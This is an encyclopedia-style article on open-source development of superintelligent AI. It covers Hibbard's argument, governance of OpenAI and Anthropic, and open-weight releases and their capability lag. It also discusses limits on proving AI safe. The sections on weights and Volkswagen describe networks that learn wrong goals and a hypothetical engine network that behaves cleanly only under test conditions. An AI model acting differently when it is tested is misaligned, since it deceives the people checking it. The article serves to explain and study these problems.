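# Open-source development of superintelligent AI, and the legal and economic changes needed to keep it serving people

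## The proposal to build superintelligent machines in the open

Open-source development of superintelligent AI is the proposal that people trying to build machines much more intelligent than humans at nearly all tasks should publish their designs, so that anyone can study, criticise and copy them. Nobody has published such a machine, since the strongest AI models of late 2026 surpass people in only some fields. The proposal also calls for legal and economic changes. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, combined these ideas in a short 2008 paper, *Open Source AI*. He argued that superintelligent machines would wreck society under present laws and economic arrangements, and that open design would help people change those arrangements and keep some of their values.

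### Friendly AI and Hibbard's five premises

Hibbard joined an argument that began in 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit, introduced the term "Friendly AI". Goertzel and Pitt (2012) recount in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that Yudkowsky meant advanced systems that act with human benefit in mind. He wanted a design that people could prove friendly and that would stay friendly however far the machine developed. In 2006 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove something narrower, that the machine would keep its friendly intentions. Hibbard sided with Legg, arguing that a machine has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, so a proof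 about intentions needs a proof about achievements. That step is open to doubt, since a machine can keep an intention and fail to carry it out. But his case for openness doesn't depend on that step, because he added that mathematicians often make mistakes in proofs and that open publication is the best way to catch them.

Hibbard also disagreed with the Institute about politics. Its leader called for strict constraints on AI design and, in Hibbard's reading, despised politics and public opinion. Hibbard asked who but governments would enforce the constraints. He had argued for government regulation of AI since 2002. His 2008 argument can be divided into five premises (the numbering is not his).

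1. People will build superintelligent machines during the twenty-first century. Neuroscientists keep finding correlations between brain activity and mental activity, which would be absurd coincidences if brains did not explain minds. If physical brains do explain minds, engineers will sooner or later build artificial ones.
2. Under present law and economics, these machines would bring social chaos. They would do every job more efficiently than people, so unemployment would reach 100 per cent, and their owners would grow very rich while most people lost any way to support themselves. People could also extend their own brains artificially, and each person's intelligence would then depend on what they could afford. Those who could afford little would no longer understand the languages of the most intelligent people and machines, and would drop out of any meaningful politics. A small group might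 use AI to rule everyone else.
3. Law and the economy must therefore change, and the changes must include constraints on how people design AI. Law and public opinion must come to treat the designers of AI, and the managers who control the resources for it, as agents of all humanity.
4. Open design helps with this. Transparency is the essential tool against agents who serve themselves at the expense of those they represent. An open design lets as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws. It also sets a cooperative tone in a political debate that was bound to be strenuous, by reassuring the public that they and the experts they trust have a part in the decision.
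5. People can meet the danger that malicious or incompetent builders will use the open designs to make harmful AIs. Benign and competent builders must outcompete them, and the benign builders' AIs must take up the task of stopping the harmful ones.

The argument depends most on premise 5, which rests on several forecasts. Hibbard expected gradual progress up to human-level intelligence, with talking computers and household robots giving the public plenty of warning. Some of his contemporaries instead feared a "hard takeoff", in which the first machine to reach that level improves itself so fast that nobody has time to react. Hibbard thought that going beyond the human level might take further years or even decades, because a brain must spend time learning from the world. Given that interval, he expected democratic governments to win the race with an open design, because they control more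 technological resources than any other institution. He also thought AI likely to appear first in a liberal democracy.

Secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons seemed to him a poor model for AI. Those weapons only kill and harm, and the elites who hold their secrets have reason not to use them, because they would destroy productive capacity and lose their legitimacy. An elite that used AI selfishly would gain power without losing productive capacity, and could use AI to stop anyone else from developing it.

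The first three premises do not mention openness. Someone could accept all three and still want a guarded government laboratory, so the case for open design depends on premises 4 and 5. Hibbard's evidence for premise 4 came from his own experience. In 1989 he published Vis5D, the first open-source system for three-dimensional visualisation, and two more open systems followed. The problems he had feared did not occur. Users were generous and helpful, and the mailing lists never had a flame war, while users of a proprietary system in his own department lived with mistrust and technical problems. He called this evidence anecdotal. It also concerns data-visualisation software, which a malicious user could do little harm with.

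Premise 3 is underdeveloped in a different way, because Hibbard did not say which economic arrangements should replace the present ones. He proposed that question as a topic for the workshop he was addressing.

### From OpenCog to the petition for transparent AI

The Singularity Institute itself had meanwhile begun to sponsor OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with general rather than specialised ability. It did so under Ben Goertzel, who became its Director of Research in early 2007. Five years later, Goertzel and Pitt defended the open approach with more reservations than Hibbard had shown. They distrusted self-appointed elites, and they pointed out that outsiders can subvert or overpower a closed group and that its own members can defect. They also recognised the risk that terrorists would turn a public project into something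 terrible. They thought nobody could weigh these risks rigorously, described their preference for openness as intuitive, and said neither approach was a panacea.

In December 2015 the idea gained rich backers when Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and others founded OpenAI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that OpenAI had built openness into its brand identity. Musk's reasoning resembled Hibbard's fifth premise. He argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would hold an AI "superpower". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in December 2015 with *Should AI Be Open?*, which became the popular statement of the case against openness.

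In 2016 Hibbard, Goertzel and three co-authors launched a public petition with the Ethiopian firm iCog Labs. *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* widened the 2008 proposal by asking for openness about what people use AI for as well as how it works. The group wrote that an AI that talks as well as a person could slip persuasion into ordinary conversation, and that people can resist such persuasion only if they can see it. They also expected an open technology to reach poor countries sooner, because local enthusiasts could adapt it before any company found a profit there. They conceded that closed development had far more money, staff and computing power.

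By then some writers were treating openness as several separate choices. In *Clopen AI*, Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) distinguished technical information, such as research papers, data and source code, from strategic information, such as a developer's goals, its forecasts and the membership of its ethics board. She thought releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be extremely unsafe, but releasing none would also be a bad idea. As a compromise, she suggested publishing the objective function, the part of the code that scores a system's behaviour during training, and withholding the optimisation code. The public could then check whether the objective represented society's values.

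Most later writers use Bostrom's terms for two problems that extremely advanced AI raises. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people or institutions empowered by such AI to use it for the common good. A dictator with a perfectly obedient AI has solved the control problem but not the political problem. A well-meaning laboratory whose AI pursues some aim of its own has failed to solve the control problem, despite its good intentions.

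Hibbard's second and third premises are mostly about the political problem, whereas his hope that many readers will find the flaws in a design is about control. Bostrom thought that openness could help with the political problem but make control harder. It makes one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, but it also makes the race to build it closer, which leaves less room for caution. He favoured openness about safety methods and goals, and was much less sure about code and scientific results.

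### What a developer can publish

When Hibbard wrote of an open-source design, he did not distinguish between a machine's program and what the machine has learned. That distinction matters for present AI models, which consist of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. In training, a computer runs the program on a mass of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. Developers then usually continue with fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. A developer can therefore publish the weights alone, or add the code, the data, the training recipe (the sequence of stages and settings) and the documentation. Bostrom's other dimensions of openness are safety methods, what the developer's systems can do, and the organisation's goals. He saw no natural upper limit to openness, and imagined a laboratory with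 cameras and microphones always on, so that outsiders could listen to its management meetings.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) orders the usual options for releasing a model from least to most open. The least open models are not available to outsiders at all. Next are models that people can use through a chat application, a programming interface, or a service that also lets them fine-tune. All of these count as closed, because outsiders can use them only through the developer's service, if at all. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are more open. The most open option is to publish the weights, data and code with no restriction on use.

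People often use "open source" loosely for any model that isn't closed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the complete code that trains and runs the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the dataset itself. The terms must also let anyone use, study, change and share the system for any purpose. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) sets a higher bar in *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), calling for either the data or a thoroughly documented, auditable account of it. Its director, James Landay, calls the release of weights alone "open distribution".

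Two 2026 releases mark the ends of this range. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. 吕 (2026), in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, a report in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, lists what Moonshot released, and Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* notes what it withheld. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the other release, a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi.

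| Component | K2-Horizon (fully open) | Kimi K3 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Final weights of all six models, plus 380 checkpoints (saved states, most from partway through training) | Final weights |
| Code | All training, evaluation and infrastructure code, in 17 repositories | Three pieces of infrastructure code |
| Training data | 21.6 terabytes for the first and longest training stage; code to regenerate the data for later stages | Complete data withheld |
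| Training recipe | Described stage by stage, with logs of 58 training runs | Technical report; parts of the process withheld |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 (one dataset under CC BY 4.0) | Modified MIT licence |

Outsiders get more from K2-Horizon than the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Kimi K3 does not meet that definition, though anyone with the hardware can run, change and share it.

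### Why weights do not read like source code

Someone who reads an ordinary program's code can usually find the line that shows its purpose. For example, if an engineer wants a boiler alarm to sound whenever two sensors give different readings, she writes a line that compares the readings and sounds the alarm if they differ. Someone else can check that line against what she promised.

Now suppose that she trains a tiny network to do the job, and that in all her training examples each sensor reads either 0 or 1. The network has two intermediate units, *p* and *q*. Each adds up the readings, multiplied by its weights, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The alarm sounds when the network's output exceeds one half. Training could end in either of these networks:

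- Network A: *p* = max(0, *a* + *b*), *q* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), output = *p* − 2*q*.
- Network B: *p* = max(0, *a* − *b*), *q* = max(0, *b* − *a*), output = *p* + *q*.

Network A's weights file is the list 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, and network B's is the list 1, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Nothing in either list corresponds to the word "disagree".

| Readings (*a*, *b*) | The engineer's rule | Output of A | Output of B |
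|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | silent | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | alarm | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | alarm | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | silent | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | alarm | 0 | 2 |

The networks behave identically on the first four rows, which cover every case in the training data. In the fifth row, which is new, one sensor reads 2 and the other reads 0, but network A does not respond. It had learned to respond when the readings add up to about one, which coincided with disagreement in every training example. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data but carries over wrongly to new situations.

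A patient reader can find the fault in a network of eight numbers by doing the algebra, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion numbers. The example also bears on Krakovna's compromise, because both networks earn a perfect score under the same objective function. Publishing that function would show the public what the engineer rewarded, but not which of the two networks she got.

Weights are still useful. An outsider who has them can run the network on readings of 2 and see the alarm fail, or study the network's individual units. Studying a model's internals this way is called interpretability, and Bengio and colleagues found that developers had made little use of it in production systems by early 2026. A fully open release also includes the training data, which a weights-only release leaves out. Anyone who read the engineer's examples would notice that no sensor ever read more than 1, and would know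 to test higher readings.

### Open models in late 2026

Most of the strong open-weight models come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are closed and mostly American. OpenAI sells its best models as a service, and it published no weights for a general-purpose language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and the two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Hibbard's guess that liberal democracies would lead has held up so far for closed frontier models, but it fits open models badly.

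Fully open models can perform well. The largest K2-Horizon model ranks first or second on most tests of coding and multi-step tool use in its makers' comparison with four open-weight models released around the same time. Its main weakness is expert-level science. It has 375 billion parameters (roughly, weights), less than a seventh as many as Kimi K3.

The usual measure of the gap between open and closed models is the capability lag, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Testers give both kinds of model the same tasks, find the earlier closed model that matches the open one, and count the months between their release dates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Its testers set 70 short security tasks and allowed five attempts at each.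 GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. The testers then ran longer simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack that they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of just under seven months.

Others measure overall ability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has its own aggregate measure. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's result for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* contains further measurements.

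| Source | Models or date | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | Prominent benchmarks | Under a year |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | April 2026 | General ability | About 8 months |
| AISI | Open models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
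| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month and eight-month estimates for general ability probably differ more because of method than because of any change in the models. Epoch averaged over the best open models of several months, while CAISI tested a single model against the American frontier on a different set of tasks. The two most recent figures for hacking agree fairly well. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates what open models can do, since its testers made no special effort to get the best performance from them. It trusts its results from simulated attacks less than those from short tasks because it has fewer simulated attacks.

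Measuring the lag in months can also misrepresent the size of the gap. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the institute declined to predict whether open models would repeat them. When CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, it performed significantly below the newest frontier models, although Moonshot's Kimi team had described its overall performance as only somewhat behind the best closed models. The method also leaves out models that companies have not released.

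Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few people can run it. Its weights fill about 1.4 terabytes. The model saves computation by activating only 104 billion of its parameters at a time, but all of them have to sit in fast memory for it to answer at a useful speed. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, estimated for the Japanese outlet ASCII that running it this way would take 12 to 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips and a system costing 100 to 200 million yen, or roughly a million US dollars. Companies and universities can consider spending that much, but private individuals cannot. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from people with ample resources, because both running and fine-tuning them take skill and a great deal of compute (computing hardware and running time).

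The hardware needed for a given level of ability shrinks over time, however. *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, found a correlation of 0.82 between the parameter counts of nine open-weight models and their scores. Yet one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with roughly half a trillion parameters, beat three models with about a trillion, and Kimi K3.1 Pro gained 3.5 points over Kimi K3 at the same size, through further training alone. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the frontier models of a year earlier or less. If that pace holds, the cost of hardware keeps a given level of ability from individuals for about a year after it first appears.

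## AI developers as agents of humanity

Premise 4 starts from the fact that modern societies rely on specialists, many of whom make decisions on behalf of other people, as legislators do for citizens and executives do for shareholders. Hibbard calls it corruption when these specialists serve themselves instead. Transparency guards against corruption by letting people see what their representatives decide and stand to gain.

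Hibbard reasoned that building a superintelligent machine will take extreme expertise and great resources, so a small number of designers and managers will make choices that affect everyone. "Whether they like it or not", he wrote, they represent the interests of all humanity. Neither law nor public opinion treats them as representatives, so they may feel no need to act as such, and even those who accept the role will face intense temptation. He argued that once law and public opinion recognised them as humanity's agents, preventing corruption would require transparency, including an open-source design.

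AI developers don't represent everyone just because their work affects everyone. A driver must take care not to hit pedestrians, but doesn't have to put their interests ahead of his own. Under the common law, an agent acts with the principal's consent and under the principal's control, and humanity has neither hired any AI company nor given it instructions. A trustee is a closer match, since he can owe loyalty to people who never chose him, including children not yet born. The usual reason for imposing such a duty applies to AI. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a proposal for chatbots that owe loyalty to their users, explains that physicians and lawyers have fiduciary duties (legal duties to act in someone else's interest) because their expertise would otherwise let them take advantage of the people who depend on them. The builders of superintelligent machines would have a far larger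 advantage over everyone else. Hibbard's claim therefore works better as a proposal for a new duty than as a description of an existing one.

### Who could enforce a duty to humanity

A legal duty needs a beneficiary, a definite requirement, and someone who can enforce it. The corporate forms that AI companies use differ on all three. The table covers companies incorporated in Delaware, as most large American companies are.

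| Form | Whose interests the directors must serve | Who can hold them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Stockholders' financial interests | Stockholders |
| Public benefit corporation | A balance of stockholders' finances, the people whom the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit | Stockholders with 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less |
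| OpenAI since October 2025 | The same balance, but only the company's mission on matters of safety and security | OpenAI's nonprofit, which appoints and removes the directors; the attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| Anthropic | The same balance, with the responsible development of advanced AI as the stated benefit | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and removes most directors; stockholders, as in any public benefit corporation |

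In an ordinary corporation, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026), directors may consider other people only as far as doing so makes money for stockholders. Public benefit corporation status removes that limit but gives the public no claim against the company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. A decision that balances stockholders' interests with the public's satisfies the directors' duties if it is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could approve it. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders. Giving up the status has also been easier since 2020, when Delaware dropped its supermajority vote requirement.

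A Delaware court first ruled on these duties in July 2026. Two investors had financed a privately held public benefit corporation on terms that would raise their holding from about 25 per cent of the stock to nearly 85 per cent, and other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. Directors of an ordinary corporation must seek the best value for stockholders when they sell control. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, report that the court dismissed the claims, holding that this duty did not apply because the directors had to balance all three interests. The ruling lets directors put humanity ahead of a rich buyer but does little to make them do so.

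In its 2018 charter, OpenAI used language close to Hibbard's, writing "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." But it rejected his conclusion that this duty calls for open-source development. It predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, while making it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards.

When OpenAI wrote that sentence, its nonprofit form gave the duty some legal support. *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* (Latsonas, 2026) recounts that the founding certificate dedicated OpenAI's property to safe AI research and ruled out private gain. Donors and beneficiaries generally cannot sue an American charity for straying from its purpose, so the state attorney general does it for them. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI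 recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, who is elected by that state's voters, therefore legally represents humanity in at least one AI company.

The arrangement has had trouble withstanding financial pressure. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had no duty to earn profits for investors, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for his return. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he was back after five days and that two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company needed the investors and staff who objected.

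OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pushed back, and in October 2025 they accepted a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The attorneys general get advance notice of important governance changes and, as Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* notes, reserve the right to go to court. The conditions Delaware announced do not oblige OpenAI to publish weights, code or training data. If OpenAI did publish weights, the committee's power to halt releases would matter most beforehand, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

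Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose in court. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, and he accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of stealing a charity. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that he wanted more than $100 billion for the nonprofit and the removal of both men. In May 2026 a jury found unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims. The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Under their instructions, the jurors then skipped the question of whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and no court has yet decided what a duty to humanity required of OpenAI. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* describes a second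 stage of the case, about competition between AI companies, which continued alongside court-ordered mediation.

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. They cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they choose most of the directors, who can. The founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Boston 25 News, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. The public has no vote in choosing the trustees, and people who own no shares cannot enforce the company's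 balancing duty in court.

### A smaller beneficiary than humanity

Latsonas doubts that a duty as broad as OpenAI's can bind anyone. People's interests conflict, so a company can defend almost any decision as good for some part of humanity. The attorneys general addressed this by turning the broad duty into narrow conditions that an outsider can check, such as who sits on which board. Hibbard's proposal would need similar conditions.

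Legal scholars have mostly treated the individual user as the beneficiary of developers' duties. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies four traditional duties to the developers of AI assistants: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Under the duty of loyalty, a company could still make money but could not design an assistant that keeps people hooked at the expense of their welfare. The duty of candour is closest to Hibbard's idea of transparency. These obligations would be new. The law firm ZwillGen points out that developers have no inherent fiduciary relationship with end users today, although a hospital, law firm or wealth manager that deploys their system does. Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain earlier proposed making digital platforms "information fiduciaries". According to Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, the proposal shaped academic debate but never took hold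 in law.

A court could handle a duty to users more easily than a duty to humanity, because an identifiable plaintiff would have an identifiable loss. But an assistant that is perfectly loyal to its user can help that user manipulate everyone else, and social manipulation was the outcome Hibbard feared most. The duty also depends on the developer's control over the system. If a clinic downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it, the clinic controls what patients see, and it already owes them loyalty. If a person runs the model at home, there is no intermediary, and only the choices made in training remain to be regulated. The legal scholar Sharma (2025) has proposed rules for engineering decisions of that kind.

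### From transparency to published source

Even if AI developers owe humanity loyalty and candour, it does not follow that they must publish their source code. Hibbard's main example in arguing for that further duty was Volkswagen. In 2015 American regulators announced that software in the company's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) argued that trade secrecy had let Volkswagen misrepresent what the software did. He saw public anger at the company as a model for how people should respond to secret, large-scale AI projects.

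The example supports openness, but it also shows how much people can learn without it. Researchers at West Virginia University had already found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, without reading any of the code. Published code could have revealed the trick sooner, and would have shown that it was deliberate, but only if the cars ran the same code. A company willing to cheat a test might also publish a clean version and install another, so somebody would still have to compare the two.

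Suppose that Volkswagen had trained a network to run the engine. Engineers score it on clean exhaust in simulated laboratory tests, and on power and fuel economy in simulated road driving. The steering wheel barely moves in a laboratory, so training could produce a network that cleans the exhaust only when the wheel is still. Nobody would have written that rule, and it would be as hard to see in the weights as what the two alarm networks had learned. An outsider with the weights could run the network twice, changing only the steering, and see the emissions rise. But she would have to think of trying this, and she would get the idea from the scoring rules.

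| What the developer discloses | What people can learn from it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the system behaves in any situation they think to try | What the developer wanted; what others use the system for |
| Training data, scoring rules and operators' instructions | What the developer rewarded and asked for | What the network actually learned |
| Records of use | Who uses the system, and for what | How it would behave in situations that have not come up |
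| Everything, but only to inspectors | Whatever the inspectors choose to report, including whether the system in service is the one they examined | Whatever they leave out |

The second row matters most for judging whether an agent is loyal. Hibbard came close to it in *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* (2023), where he asked for source code, design documents, training procedures, and the goals and instructions that owners and operators give their systems. His list does not mention weights, so a developer could meet it without giving the public a working copy, although a rich competitor could use the same documents to build one.

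Hibbard also wanted the public to know what people use AI for, and publishing weights makes that harder. A company that runs a closed model can record every conversation and could disclose patterns in them without naming users. Once thousands of people run their own copies, no single organisation holds the records. As a remedy, Hibbard proposed in 2023 that any AI system that communicates with the public and is not totally transparent be denied internet access. Operators of downloaded copies would then also have to disclose their purposes, but authorities could enforce this only against operators they could find.

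### Publication or inspectors

Inspectors seem to offer most of this at lower risk, since they could examine a system without showing malicious builders how to copy it. Hibbard objected that inspection was open to regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they supervise. He thought AI was an ideal candidate for capture because few outsiders understand the technology well enough to notice. With control of humanity at stake, he would not trust any small group with secret knowledge of the details. Someone would have to analyse the same huge amount of information either way, and he expected public analysis to be more thorough. Scott Alexander's essay had contrasted reckless developers with a "Dr. Good" who would use a head start responsibly, and Hibbard asked how anyone would know which kind a developer was.

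Hibbard's worry about capture is reasonable, though he named no captured regulator and gave no estimate of how often capture happens. Publication has a related weakness. Few people could analyse all the training data released with K2-Horizon, so the rest of the public would still depend on experts, some of whom work for the industry. Hibbard's own *We Need AI Transparency* (2019) proposed that experts examine known AI systems to enforce disclosure. Inspection and publication can work together. Inspectors can check that the disclosures match the system in service, and publishing the goals, scoring rules and inspectors' findings lets others check the inspectors.

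Hibbard's position on transparency hardened. In *AI Development Should Be More Transparent* (2015) he accepted that competing organisations have valid reasons for secrecy and asked for a balance between their interests and the public's. By 2019 he wanted complete transparency, with a possible national security exception for systems that do not interact with the public. This exception is in tension with his 2008 warning about rule by a small group, because a military system that plans operations or sifts surveillance data could give its owners that power without ever interacting with the public. For such systems he suggested treaties modelled on those against biological weapons.

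Bostrom's analysis suggests that developers can provide part of the benefit without publishing the whole design. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else. He welcomed openness about goals and governance because it should help projects with widely appealing aims, and because rivals who trust each other's aims feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. He also noted that the public can prepare for advanced AI if it knows what developers can do and plan to do, without seeing their code. He did not estimate how much of the total benefit these kinds of openness provide.

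Disclosing an AI system's goals and limits gives the agency argument considerable support, because people judging an agent mostly need to know the agent's purposes and the limits on its power. But a developer's stated goals may be false, just as Volkswagen's advertising was when it called its diesel cars clean. Openness about goals restrains a dishonest developer only if someone can test the system against them. Even an honest developer may be wrong about which goal a neural network has learned.

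### Openness and cooperation

Hibbard also expected open design to make the politics of AI more cooperative. His evidence was the friendliness of the communities around Vis5D and his later systems, which impressed him enough to change his general political attitudes. But users of data-display software lose nothing when others also use it well, while companies and states competing over AI often think they lose when their rivals use it well. In 2016 he hoped that the best developers would refuse to work on secret projects, and he cited Google DeepMind's open-source releases as a sign of this, but the frontier models of late 2026 are closed.

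Countries now compete over open models. Hedlin argues for American leadership in open-weight models, a field that Chinese companies now lead, and treats it as one that a country can win or lose. Kreps raised the possibility that competition from open Chinese models will lead American companies to rethink their safeguards. Openness has made some joint work easier, since nobody needs Moonshot's permission to examine Kimi K3, and the American and British government institutes tested it together. But the United States and Britain are allies, and they were testing a rival country's model.

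Bostrom described a more plausible way for openness to produce goodwill. Developers who expect to share in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. But the promise to share has to be hard to withdraw, and a developer that can stop publishing when its systems become powerful has not made such a promise. He also suggested that rivals could hold each other's stock or run joint research ventures, which would give each a stake in the others' success without publishing any code. In its charter, OpenAI similarly promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to start helping it. OpenAI leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so a rival cannot count on that help in advance.

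## Many people searching for errors

A developer who is loyal to humanity can still build a harmful machine by mistake. Yudkowsky hoped to rule out such mistakes by proving that an AI would stay friendly. Hibbard wrote that if nobody can give that guarantee, the next best approach is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws in the design.

### Whether anyone can prove friendliness

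Legg and Yudkowsky debated this on Legg's blog in September 2006, with Yudkowsky defending a proof that covered only the machine's intentions. His model was the way microprocessor designs are proved correct. According to *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), he had explained in 2005 that no known program could prove a chip design correct unaided, but that people can choose the intermediate steps and have a machine check them. He did not think such a proof gave certainty, since the axioms might be inconsistent. But if they are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. That matters for a machine that keeps rewriting itself. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting its goals, the goals would survive a thousand rewrites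 only about 37 per cent of the time. If the machine proved each rewrite correct, these small risks would not accumulate.

Nintil's blog post *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* shares Legg's pessimism but concedes that his sketch of a proof "wasn't solid" in the end. Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, did publish a related result about programs that predict sequences. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any rich enough consistent system of mathematics leaves some truths unprovable, limits what anyone can prove about these programs once they are more than moderately complex. This makes it hard to prove that a machine is both powerful and safe, because one would first have to prove that it is powerful. A reader replying to the Nintil post pointed out that one could instead assume the machine is powerful and prove only that, if so, it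 is safe.

More generally, no program can correctly determine, for every AI, whether it would ever do something forbidden. If such a program existed, someone could give it an AI that runs a calculation and does the forbidden thing only if the calculation ends. The program's answer would then reveal whether the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine that for every calculation.

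Jilk (2016) proved the general version in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*. He represents an agent as a policy, which chooses each action from the history of what the agent has perceived and done, and a standard of conduct as a set of acceptable histories. An agent meets the standard if, whenever its history is acceptable, its next action keeps the history acceptable however the world responds. If the standard forbids something and always leaves at least one permitted action, no program can decide for every policy whether the agent meets the standard.

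That result concerns all possible agents, so it does not prevent proofs about particular ones. For example, an agent that never acts is easy to prove harmless. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AIs only from operations that people have already proved safe. Jilk doubts that this kind of approach will scale, because a developer would have to redo the proof after every revision, and the proof for a system that learns would have to cover every history it might learn from.

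Jilk also tests the argument about intentions with an imagined machine in which one small component is meant to indicate whether the machine's intentions are good, but its output is always "good". The developer could easily prove that this output never changes, but the machine's behaviour would depend on everything outside the component. The example supports Hibbard's view that a proof about intentions is not enough. It also counts against his claim that proving intentions requires proving achievements, because here the proof about intentions is trivial and the proof about achievements may be impossible.

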